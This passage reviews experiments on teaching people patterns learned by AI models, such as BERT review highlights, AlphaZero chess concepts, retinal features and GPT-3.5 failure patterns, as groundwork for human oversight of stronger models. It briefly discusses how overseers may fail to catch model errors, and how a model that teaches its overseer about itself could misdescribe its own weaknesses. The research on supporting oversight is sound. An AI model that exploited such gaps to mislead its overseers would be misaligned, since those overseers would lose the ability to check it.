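The experiment had 480 online workers in six groups of 80. Three groups took a tutorial of ten worked examples, and the other three had no training. Everyone then judged 20 reviews in which the ten words that most influenced a model's answer were highlighted. Nobody saw the answer itself, because people might have done better with BERT just by copying its more accurate answers.

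For the linear classifier, the highlights were the same red and green ones as before. Some of the people who worked with BERT saw red and green highlights based on weights from the word-deletion method LIME. Others saw highlights based on attention, the numbers that set how much BERT draws on each word when it combines the words of a review. Attention values run from 0 to 1, so they show that a word mattered but not which answer it supported, and these highlights had only one colour.

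Each tutorial used the same kind of highlights as the test that followed it. The researchers chose the ten examples separately for each kind and left out the written guidelines because those came from research on linear classifiers. Slides from a talk by Lai and colleagues give each group's average accuracy.

| Source of highlights | No training | After training | Gain (points) | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
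| Linear classifier | 64.1% | 72.8% | 8.7 | 86.3% |
| BERT, by LIME | 59.2% | 64.9% | 5.7 | 90.9% |
| BERT, by attention | 54.1% | 58.2% | 4.1 | 90.9% |

Trained people did better than untrained people with every kind of highlight, and the overall effect of training was statistically significant (p < 0.001). But the source of the highlights mattered more, accounting for 13% of the variation in people's scores, compared with 5% for training. People who had no training but saw the linear classifier's highlights did about as well as people who had trained with BERT and LIME.

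So the gain survived the change of model, but people did best with the weaker one. After training, people were still less accurate than the model, and the gap grew from 13.5 points with the linear classifier to 26 points with BERT, even with LIME. On 20 reviews, BERT would get about 18 right and the trained LIME group about 13.

In the table, training added 3.8 points more with the linear classifier than it did on average with BERT. The study's main text doesn't report a test of this difference. A rough test based on the published averages and effect sizes gives a p-value of about 0.26 and a 95% interval from about −1 to 9 points. The benefit of training may have been half as large with BERT, or it may not have shrunk at all.

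### Why people did worse with BERT

Lai and colleagues expected the simpler model to be more useful, partly because their earlier work had found its important words more consistent. The simpler model gives each word a fixed weight, so "Chicago" points to "fake" equally strongly in every review. LIME estimates each word's importance separately for each review, so the same word can look important in one and trivial in the next, which makes patterns harder to learn from ten examples.

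The attention highlights also didn't show which label each word supported, so their weak results may have little to do with BERT. In the previous experiment, single-colour highlights from the linear classifier hadn't significantly improved trained people's accuracy either. When LIME was used to show which label each word supported in BERT's predictions, people scored five to seven points higher than with attention.

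Comparing LIME with the linear classifier is fairer, since both produce red and green highlights. But the linear classifier's weights are the actual terms of its calculation, so the balance of colours nearly reveals its answer. LIME only approximates what BERT does, so its colours may be a less reliable guide to BERT's answer. Some of the difference could therefore come from the explanation method, and a better one might have made BERT more useful to people. The experiment can't separate the effect of the method from a difficulty in the model itself.

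It also can't show whether training helped people catch BERT's errors, because they never had an answer from BERT to accept or reject.

### Michie's criterion

The idea that a learning program should be able to teach people long predates these experiments. In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie distinguished three grades of machine learning. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches a person what it has learned, and that person then performs better than they would by studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes ultra-strong learning as a central goal for AI systems that do science, on the grounds that people should not have to accept a machine's discoveries on authority.

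Michie's comparison is stricter than the one in the hotel-review experiments, where untrained people had no lesson and trained people got practice, correct answers and highlights together. No group studied the same reviews and correct answers without the highlights. Part of the gain could therefore have come from practice at judging reviews, and that part would have appeared whichever model supplied the highlights.

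Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned the criterion into a measurement:

explanatory effect = accuracy after studying the machine's explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

Both accuracies refer to new cases. A positive result means that the explanation helped, and a negative one that it did harm.

### The cognitive window

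Ai and colleagues proposed that an explanation can help only if it falls within a "cognitive window", with one limit on how hard the rule is to learn and another on how hard it is to use.

The limit on learning treats a person as someone who searches through possible rules for one that fits. The number of rules to search is

(m × p^(1+j))^n

Here n is the number of statements in the rule, m is the number of templates that a statement can follow, p is the number of concepts that can fill them, and j is the largest number of conditions in a template. The researchers' game had four templates, two concepts and at most two conditions, so each statement could take 4 × 2³ = 32 forms. A rule with two statements is one of about a thousand possibilities, a rule with four is one of about a million, and a rule with seven is one of about 34 billion. If the machine's rule requires a bigger search than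 people can manage, the theory predicts that the explanation will make them perform worse, because they learn only part of the rule.

The limit on use is based on the number of symbols a person has to keep in mind while applying the rule. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each of its nine squares. A move from one board to another counts as 21, since it involves two boards and the move itself. The rule's total mental load is the sum of all its steps. Ai and colleagues compare this with the load of solving the problem using only the most basic knowledge of the game. If the machine's rule doesn't reduce the load, they expect no benefit from explaining it.

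### When an explanation made people worse

The researchers first tried teaching noughts and crosses itself, in three trials, and found no consistent effect. Adults already knew the game, and the information overwhelmed pupils at a German middle school. The researchers then disguised the game as the Island Game. Its nine territories lie on three islands and carry symbols for resources, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning lines correspond exactly to those of noughts and crosses, but few players would notice.

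A program learned rules for winning from positions one, two or three moves from victory. It had been given the concept of a pair, meaning two of the three places in a winning line, with the third empty.

Ninety online workers took a test of 15 positions, studied nine more, then took a second test with rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. For each of the nine, they chose between two moves and learned which was right. One group also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on the program's rules. The main analysis covers 58 people, 29 in each group, whose scores on the first test were close to average.

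| Position | The program's rule | People who saw the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the winning move | No better than the others |
| Win in two | Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves the opponent none | Did better than the others (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three | Make one pair, so that once the opponent blocks it you can win in two | Started level with the others, then got worse (p = 0.005) |

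The cognitive window accounts for all three results. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, because anyone who knows the game would look for that move anyway. The rule for winning in two moves is short, and counting pairs is easier than working through each of the opponent's replies. Counting pairs also saves effort in the three-move positions, but the full rule is long, at seven statements.

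This account is less secure than the fit suggests. Ai and colleagues asked participants to describe their strategies, and estimated from the descriptions that the online workers could learn rules of about two statements and a small group of students rules of about four. The descriptions were for the three-move positions, so the limit comes from the same experiment as the result it explains. None of the 86 descriptions for those positions was of high quality, with or without explanations. After correcting for testing three kinds of position, the benefit for two-move positions would also no longer be statistically significant, although the harm for three-move positions still would be.

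The student results add little. Only nine students were in the analysis, and just two of them had gone without explanations.

The harmful case matters more for oversight. People played worse after studying the explanation, even though the program's rule was correct and the explanation described it accurately. An overseer's task is harder, because the model's patterns are sometimes wrong.

### Teaching the parts first

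If people fail because the rule is too long, teaching part of it first should help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this with sorting in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*. Participants had to sort fruits by weight, using a balance scale that compared two at a time. They also learned to merge two ordered rows into a single ordered row, which is one step of an efficient sorting method.

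The researchers recruited 124 online workers and analysed the 79 who scored near the average on a reasoning test. About half learned to merge before they learned to sort, and the rest learned to sort first. In each group, some people also saw explanations of merging based on rules that a program had learned. Everyone took the sorting test last.

People who learned merging first sorted better (p = 0.001). This agrees with a calculation that Ai and colleagues made from the program's rules. Once merging is available as a concept, the rule for sorting needs three statements drawn from eight concepts, instead of five drawn from six. In simplified form, that reduces the search from 6⁵ = 7,776 possibilities to 8³ = 512.

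But people who learned merging first had also practised sorting just before the final test, whereas the others had practised sorting earlier and then spent time on merging. The researchers acknowledge that this difference in timing could have affected the scores.

The explanations had no significant effect on either merging or sorting scores. The researchers had predicted this for merging, because the program's rule was no easier to apply than the obvious method. But with only about 40 people in each group, a modest benefit could have gone undetected, so the result only weakly supports the theory.

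Explanations seemed to change how people sorted. Among the 20 people who learned merging first and saw explanations, the number who used a method resembling quicksort, an efficient algorithm, at least once rose from seven in practice to 13 in the test. However, the researchers highlighted whichever method's use had grown most in each group, which makes it easy to mistake a chance increase for learning.

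### Longer explanations from language models

In these experiments, people wrote the templates that turned a program's rules into readable explanations. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, had language models write the explanations instead. The lesson was about finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. A program had learned a strategy for choosing the best first test, which is one that rules out about half of the possible faults whatever its result. Participants then faced similar problems involving blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

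Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from practice with feedback, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem. Language models acting as judges had rated machine-written explanations above the templates from the earlier studies, but these ratings were a poor sign that people would learn. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones might do better.

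In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had done well on their first question, the experts' explanations led to better choices on the circuits than practice alone (p = 0.046) or the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). The experts had stated the core rule briefly, while the language models had written more. This fits the idea of a cognitive window, but the researchers found the pattern after the planned comparison had shown no significant difference.

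### What the window implies for the hotel reviews

Ai and colleagues define both limits for rules in formal logic, so the limits apply to word weights and neural networks only by analogy. The analogy still helps explain some of the hotel-review results.

BERT's patterns would be far harder to learn from ten examples than those of a model in which each word always points to the same answer, even if LIME described each case perfectly. Suppose a lesson covers ten words. If each word always points to the same answer, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of directions. If a word's direction can also depend on whether one of the other nine words is present, each word has 20 possible patterns instead of two, and the ten words have about 10 trillion combinations. BERT can take account of much more context than this.

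On a strict reading of the theory, BERT's explanations should then have made people worse, but people trained with them did no worse than people with no training. One possible reason is that a word list is useful even if people remember only part of it. Someone who remembers only that "Chicago" and "my" suggest a fake still has two clues, whereas someone who remembers half of a three-move strategy may make a bad move. Another possible reason is that practice with correct answers outweighed any harm from the highlights. Testing which is right would require a group that saw the same examples without highlights, which the study lacked.

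The results for colour fit the idea that mental effort limits how well people can use what they learned in training. Without highlights, people had to remember which words mattered and which answer each one pointed to, and after a tutorial they were right about 60% of the time. Red and green highlights show both. Attention highlights show only which words mattered, and trained people who saw them were right 58.2% of the time. But mental effort doesn't explain why LIME was less useful than the linear classifier, because red and green highlights take about the same effort to read whichever model they come from.

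The game experiments also suggest a remedy, since the concept of a pair made the two-move rule short enough to learn and easy enough to apply. In the hotel reviews, a broad pattern such as a reliance on prominent place names might help in the same way by replacing a list of separate words. This may partly explain why people in Qu and colleagues' experiment did better with such patterns than with highlighted words. But a concept like this has to exist before anyone can teach it, and there may not be one for everything a complex model does.

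Researchers don't know whether the gain always survives. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" for concepts that influence a model's output but that people fundamentally cannot understand. It calls the opposing conjecture explanatory optimism. The strong form of this conjecture is that people could understand even very capable systems if they had enough time, good concise explanations and aids to memory. The cognitive window doesn't contradict this, because it describes what people can learn from a brief lesson, such as half an hour of training for an overseer.

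### From a simple model to a stronger one

People learn more easily from a simple model, so a developer might train overseers on one and then have them check a stronger model's answers. Lai and colleagues did not test this, since each trained group saw highlights from the same model it had learned from. The sorting experiment doesn't settle the question either, because the linear classifier's weights are not part of BERT in the way that merging is part of sorting, and the two models may reach the same answer for different reasons.

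The linear classifier's lower accuracy limits what such a lesson could achieve by itself. On the 320 test reviews, the linear classifier made 44 errors and BERT made 29. Suppose both models were wrong on 20 of the same reviews. As there are only two possible answers, they would disagree on the 33 reviews that only one of them got wrong, and BERT would be right on 24 of those. An overseer who had learned the linear classifier's patterns perfectly, and overruled BERT whenever they indicated the other answer, would correct nine errors and introduce 24. Whatever the exact overlap, BERT must be right in most of the disagreements because it makes fewer errors in total.

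The overseer could still use the disagreements as a list of reviews to check. In this example, 27% of BERT's answers on the list would be wrong, compared with 9% overall. But the overseer would need knowledge beyond the simple model's patterns to tell the nine errors from the 24 correct answers.

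## Can people learn patterns that no human knew?

A stronger model may use patterns that no person has noticed, and an overseer who learned them would be better able to judge its answers. Chess is a good test of whether people can learn such patterns, because the best programs have long been stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach four of the world's top players ideas extracted from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. The study first appeared as a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

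The earlier paper *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many familiar human concepts in the program's network. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts unfamiliar to humans.

### Concepts as directions

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which estimates who is winning and which moves are promising, with a search that uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. As the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in this space. The further a position's activations lie along that direction, the more of the concept the position contains.

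To find a direction, they compare the continuation that AlphaZero chose in some position with a worse one that its search rejected. They then solve this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here v is the direction, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and the rejected continuation. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries. Keeping it small leaves most entries at zero, so the concept depends on only a few activations. (A v made up entirely of zeros also meets the conditions, so a working version has to exclude it.)

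Suppose the network has only three activations. After one move, the activations are (2, 5, 1) in the chosen continuation and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one. After two moves, they are (3, 6, 1) and (4, 4, 0). Only the second number is higher in the chosen continuation both times, so v = (0, 1, 0) is a solution. In the real problem, Schut and colleagues add rejected continuations that branch off at later moves, which rules out directions that fit the first comparison by chance. If a plan works by preventing something, they reverse the inequality.

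They looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one, so these positions probably involved ideas the program had learned late in its training.

### Keeping what is teachable and new

Most of the directions found this way are useless for teaching, because they describe a single position or something players already know. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove these directions.

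The first filter tested whether another AI could learn each concept. For each direction, the researchers found more positions where that direction separated AlphaZero's chosen continuation from a rejected one, and turned them into puzzles with AlphaZero's move as the answer. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the puzzles. It trained on some of the puzzles and then tried the rest. Students that trained on a concept's puzzles improved much faster than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

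The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers extracted the main directions from the activations in AlphaZero's network, once for grandmasters' games and once for AlphaZero's own games. They then tried to rebuild each concept as a weighted sum of directions from each set. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's set gave the smaller error, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 would pass both.

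Passing the second filter shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. It doesn't prove that nobody has had the idea before. Schut and colleagues say that the parts of one concept were already known separately, and that what was new was combining them in the positions they discuss.

### Teaching four world champions

The four participants were grandmasters, one the reigning world champion and the others former champions. Each first attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, without any explanation in words or labels showing which puzzles belonged together. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

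| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. This takes White an extra move, but the pawn's advance exposes Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points for six by the usual count, and have the better position. White would be losing after that trade if the pawn were not on h6.

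The players described AlphaZero's ideas as "something new" and "not natural", and one called a solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". The player who studied the concept behind the bishop move solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because it must be at least 0.3 for whole-number changes with this average and this split. The gain could still be statistically significant, but only modestly (p = 0.02 at best).

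The study also had no control group. After seeing a dozen surprising answers, a player may simply look harder for surprising moves, whichever concept the answers illustrate. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves. When they taught the student networks, they controlled for general learning by training some on random positions. A grandmaster who studied AlphaZero's continuations from unrelated positions would have provided the same comparison.

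Because only four champions took part and the concepts were heavily filtered, the study can show that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, but not how much. The champions also had an advantage that most overseers lack. AlphaZero's continuation includes the opponent's replies, so a grandmaster can play through it to see why the move works, and can check any doubtful line with a strong program. A hotel review that a model has classified as fake has no such continuation. Schut and colleagues also found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for a concept had in common, so they could not have given the players a written rule.

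### Seeing what ophthalmologists had missed

One example outside games comes from medical images. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists can't do. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, set out to find what the networks use and teach it to people.

Researchers trained a network to tell male from female eyes, using about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes. They then studied maps of the regions that influenced its answers, and pictures altered to look more male or more female to the network. The maps and altered pictures only suggested where to look, so the researchers listed 14 possible differences and measured them in new photographs. Nine appeared in a set of 100 photographs, and five of those appeared again in a separate set of 400. In male eyes, the network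 of blood vessels was longer in total, with more branches and more junctions. Vessels also covered more of one quadrant of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

The lesson took about 15 minutes. People saw a short presentation on the differences, then practised on 50 pairs of photographs, choosing the male eye in each pair and learning whether they were right. Before and after the lesson, they judged 100 pairs without feedback.

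| | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| 31 people with no experience of retinal images | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at chance and improved by about 14 points (p < 0.001). The ophthalmologists' experience with retinas gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, a skill thought to take long experience. Beginners in that study did as well as professionals once someone had explained which feature to look for. Finding the feature may be the hard part, in which case a network that finds it saves people most of the work.

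Everyone took the same lesson, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the descriptions from the effect of practice with feedback. The descriptions may have helped less than they seem to have. By a rough calculation from the 400 photographs, the strongest of the five differences would identify the male eye in only about 58% of pairs, and combining all five would not add much because four of them concern the same blood vessels. People scored 66%, so they probably learned something else from the practice pairs, unless the test photographs happened to show larger differences. Scores fell from practice to test, which suggests that some of the skill faded once the feedback stopped, although the practice pairs may have been easier.

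After the lesson, people were about as accurate as the network that had inspired it, which would choose correctly in 66% or 73% of pairs, depending on the set of photographs. But a network trained on nearly 1.8 million photographs would choose correctly in 97%, so people have still not been taught most of what that network can detect.

### Tips that seem wrong

People may also understand a pattern but refuse to use it because it contradicts their experience. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, studied this with a game in which players manage a virtual kitchen. Players assign chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and try to finish four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The chef is quick at cooking and slow at plating, the server is the reverse, and the sous-chef is average at everything.

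The researchers first recorded how people played without advice. They then had an algorithm search for the one-line rule that would improve this play most. It scores each possible tip as follows:

score(tip) = average of Q\*(s, a) over all recorded situations s

Here a is the action the player would take in situation s if they followed the tip wherever it applied and otherwise played as before. Q\* is the result of taking that action and then playing perfectly. A tip that changes two decisions and saves five steps each time therefore scores higher than one that changes eight decisions and saves one step each time. For comparison, a simpler method chose tips by how often the best strategy uses an action, regardless of how much the action matters.

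In the harder version of the game, 1,011 online workers played two rounds with a full kitchen and four more after the chef had left. The algorithm's tip for the last four rounds was "Server should cook twice". This is correct, but the players had just learned never to let the slow server cook. Experienced players from the first stage had preferred the tip "Server should cook once", which is closer to correct than never letting the server cook, but still too few.

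Among people who got the algorithm's tip, 19% played perfectly in the last round, compared with less than 1% of those who got the experienced players' tip, the simpler method's tip or no tip. The group with the algorithm's tip finished in 37.1 steps on average, and the best possible result was 34. In their first round without the chef, they did as well as people with no tip did in their fourth.

Many people did not follow the tip at first. One player wrote, "At first I didn't follow it because it seemed counter intuitive", but tried it after running into trouble and did better. The share of people who followed the tip more than doubled over the four rounds but stayed below the share who followed the experienced players' tip, even though that tip was wrong. Nobody knew whether a tip came from people or from an algorithm, so distrust of algorithms can't explain the difference. Some players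 were never persuaded, including one who tried the tip, did worse, tried it again and then gave up on it.

Those who did use it also adopted other parts of the best strategy that nobody had told them about, such as having the server chop once. The simpler method's tip, "Sous-chef should plate twice", was also part of the best strategy, but it made people perform worse. It concerned the end of the game, when little could still go wrong, and may have distracted players from the cooking, which was the bottleneck.

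The researchers could calculate the best strategy, so these patterns were new only to the players. The players could also test the tip by comparing their finishing times from one round to the next, whereas an overseer of bail decisions might wait months to learn whether a surprising pattern was right.

### The model as teacher

In all three studies, researchers prepared the lesson. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that language models do more of the teaching. A model would actively help a person understand it over several turns of conversation, using a mental model of that person, such as a record of what they have said they don't know. The person would in turn develop a better mental model of the language model.

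A tutor in conversation can find out what the learner believes, which the writer of a fixed lesson has to guess. The tutor could show the overseer a hotel review, ask what answer the model will give, and use a wrong prediction to choose the next review. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar for chess, where players could try their own moves against AlphaZero and see from its replies why it had not chosen those moves.

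A language model that converses well may not teach well. In Ai and colleagues' fault-finding lessons, language models' explanations were not significantly better than practice alone. However, those explanations were fixed texts, so the result is only weak evidence about a tutor that adapts to its student.

A more basic difficulty for overseers is that a model can teach only the weaknesses it can describe, and its descriptions may be wrong. An overseer who learns about the model from the model can miss the same errors it does. To check the lessons, the overseer would need a record of the model's actual errors kept by someone else.

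### Using a pattern and checking its use

The chess, retina and kitchen studies measured whether people could use a pattern. An overseer must also notice when a model applies the pattern wrongly, which is a different skill. The chess test scored players against AlphaZero's moves, so a player who had learned to reproduce all of them, including the mistakes, would have got every puzzle right.

The queen sacrifice suggests a way to test the second skill. The sacrifice is good with Black's pawn on h6 but loses without it. A player who has learned only that AlphaZero sometimes gives up its queen for a long-term advantage would accept it in both positions, while a player who understands what the pawn does would reject it in the second. An experiment on oversight could present pairs of positions like these, with the same proposed move, and count how often players reject the move when it is bad.

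A rough calculation for the retinal photographs shows that a partly learned pattern helps little in checking a much stronger model. Suppose a trained person who is right on 66% of pairs checks a network that is right on 73%, and the two make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the network is wrong 42% of the time, compared with 27% overall. If the network is instead right on 97% of pairs, it is wrong in only about 6% of disagreements, so the person would raise about 17 false alarms for every error caught. In practice, the person would probably catch even fewer errors, because they learned from features that a network had identified and so would probably make some of the same mistakes.

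The pattern may also change in cases the lesson didn't cover. Delavari and colleagues used only healthy eyes, and *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* suggests that eyes damaged by diabetes may show additional differences between the sexes. With a diabetic patient, someone trained on healthy eyes couldn't know how far to trust the lesson or a network that had learned the same features.

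The kitchen game comes closest to testing whether people notice that a pattern has stopped working. Keeping the server away from the stove was a good rule until the chef left, when it became a bad one. Players without a tip adjusted, often letting the server cook once, but almost none found the new best strategy in four rounds. Bastani and colleagues had even told them that the best strategy had changed, a warning that an overseer may not get.

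## Does this kind of training work with language models?

IntegrAI, the system behind the traffic-light lessons, made no measurable difference when the AI was a language model. In a parallel experiment from 2023, Mozannar and colleagues gave people four-option exam questions from MMLU, a widely used test. People saw the answer chosen by GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time, with a one-sentence explanation. The questions covered 14 subjects. GPT-3.5 was clearly better than usual at five of them and clearly worse than usual at another five, so people could learn where it was strong or weak. Trained people took seven lessons and then a 15-question test.

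| | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 52.8% | 30.6 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 72.9% | – |
| People with GPT-3.5, no lessons | 75.0% | 23.6 |
| After lessons | 74.4% | 21.0 |
| After lessons, with recommendations | 73.7% | 22.9 |
| Recommendations only | 69.8% | 29.5 |

Accuracy was 0.6 percentage points lower with the lessons. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published standard errors, is about −5 to 4 points, so a small gain is possible but one as large as the 5.4 points in the traffic-light study is unlikely. People who saw only recommendations about when to use GPT-3.5 scored five points lower than people without them, though this difference was not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.10).

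Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the null result. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people, whereas the model and people in the traffic-light study were about equally accurate. GPT-3.5's explanations also sometimes revealed its errors, for example by stating that a question did not specify which president it meant, so people could spot those errors without any lesson.

### Failure patterns worth teaching

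Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, went back over this result to find out where the approach breaks down. They started by asking whether a language model's errors form groups that are worth a lesson at all. They judge a group of questions by two measures:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all of the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

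Suppose a model answers 1,000 school maths problems and gets 100 wrong.

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying fractions | 24 | 36 | 24% | 0.67 |
| Word problems | 70 | 430 | 70% | 0.16 |
| Fractions with a denominator of 17 | 3 | 1 | 3% | 3.00 |

Word problems account for most of the errors, but an overseer who distrusted them all would be wrong six times out of seven. The model usually fails when the denominator is 17, but the overseer will rarely meet such a problem. Multiplying fractions is the best subject for a lesson because these problems are common and the model gets 40% of them wrong.

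Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one in three of the group's questions wrong. They say the right threshold depends on the stakes, and that a lower one might suit medical diagnosis.

By this standard, GPT-3.5 had failure patterns to teach. All five maths subjects in MMLU met it, so the lesson would simply be to distrust the model on maths. Two of the health subjects also met it, and they accounted for 36.7% of the errors in that area. Stringham and colleagues also used MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems labelled with the skill each one requires. Five of its 49 skills met the standard for GPT-3.5. They left out one further skill, on which accuracy was 0%, so that it wouldn't distort the results, although a skill that a model always gets wrong would be the easiest failure pattern to teach.

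### Finding the patterns automatically

Most collections of past cases don't come with labels like these, so a developer needs software to find the patterns. Stringham and colleagues tested four methods, including IntegrAI, on questions whose patterns they already knew from the labels. The simplest method was to give GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, all the wrongly answered questions and ask what they had in common.

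Another language model scored how well the descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Its scores for the simplest method agreed closely with a person's. Averaged over the seven combinations of model and question set, the simplest method scored about 3.6 and IntegrAI about 2.9. Stringham and colleagues checked some descriptions by hand and concluded that those scoring 4 were usually detailed enough to teach from, while those scoring 3 often left out something important and could mislead.

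Some of the example descriptions are vague or inaccurate. For abstract algebra, IntegrAI produced "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which gives an overseer little help in recognising such problems. For multiplying and dividing fractions, the simplest method produced one description that emphasised addition and subtraction, so an overseer who learned it would check the wrong problems.

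The test was a little unfair to IntegrAI, which normally looks for cases where people misjudge the AI but here had to look only for the AI's errors. It also gave no credit for real patterns that cut across the labels. Even so, Stringham and colleagues think inaccurate descriptions may explain why the 2023 lessons didn't help.

### A test of failure prediction

They also suspected that measuring team accuracy had missed a benefit of the training, since an overseer who expects an error may not know the right answer. So they repeated the exam-question study, this time measuring how well people predicted the AI's failures. For each of 20 questions, twenty people said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. The participants then took lessons based on the 2023 descriptions and judged the same 20 questions again.

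Eighteen of the 20 participants did better after the lessons (p = 0.0009). The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is conventionally considered a large effect. People without a graduate background in computer science gained 20 percentage points, and the others gained 11 points.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The study had no control group, so some of the gain could have come from thinking about the same questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Stringham and colleagues first tried crowd workers, but they trusted only two of the six in their pilot to have understood the task.

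The scoring may also have exaggerated the gain. The researchers marked people on whether they chose the option that the lessons called for, apparently not on whether GPT-3.5 had answered the question correctly. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the lessons, and the right response to those was "uncertain". People scored 0% on these questions before the lessons, when they had no way of knowing that response was expected, and 63% afterwards. If these questions count towards the overall score, they alone would raise it by about 16 points, which is most or all of the average gain.

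The lessons were also the ones that Stringham and colleagues had suspected were too inaccurate to help. If people follow an inaccurate lesson well, a score based on that lesson will rise even if they have not become better at catching errors.

### Carrying a lesson too far

Results for individual subjects varied widely.

| Subject | Before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
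| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The lessons mentioned nearly all the subjects that improved, but none of the four that got worse. Stringham and colleagues think that people mistakenly applied the lessons to those four. One lesson was that the AI does well on questions related to sociology, and people seem to have assumed that this included moral scenarios, a subject where it was weak. Before the lessons, they predicted that it would fail 16 of the moral scenarios questions, and afterwards only three.

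People draw similar conclusions from a model's answers even when they have had no lesson. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for BERT to predict them from the text.

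These habits of generalisation can make a better model more harmful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user tries the first model and correctly decides to use it only for arithmetic. The user then sees the second model solve a multivariable problem and concludes that it can do all maths. If the user has 100 questions of each kind, the first model gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while the second gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is better off with the weaker model.

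Vafa and colleagues found this effect with real models. Larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them when the stakes were low. When the stakes were high, the largest models, such as GPT-4, could do worse, because people became overconfident in them after a short interaction. The people in the survey saw only one answer at a time from an unnamed model, so they had less evidence about the model than an overseer who works with the same one every day.

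Contrasting examples, like those in the earlier lesson on plants, might limit this kind of overgeneralisation. For example, showing a moral scenario that the model got wrong alongside the sociology lesson could have kept people from applying that lesson to moral scenarios.

### What a stronger model leaves to teach

On the school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, the stronger model, had one such skill, which covered 11.2%. Stringham and colleagues point out that one pattern is easier to remember than five, but an overseer who learned GPT-4o's pattern perfectly would still have no warning of 89% of its errors.

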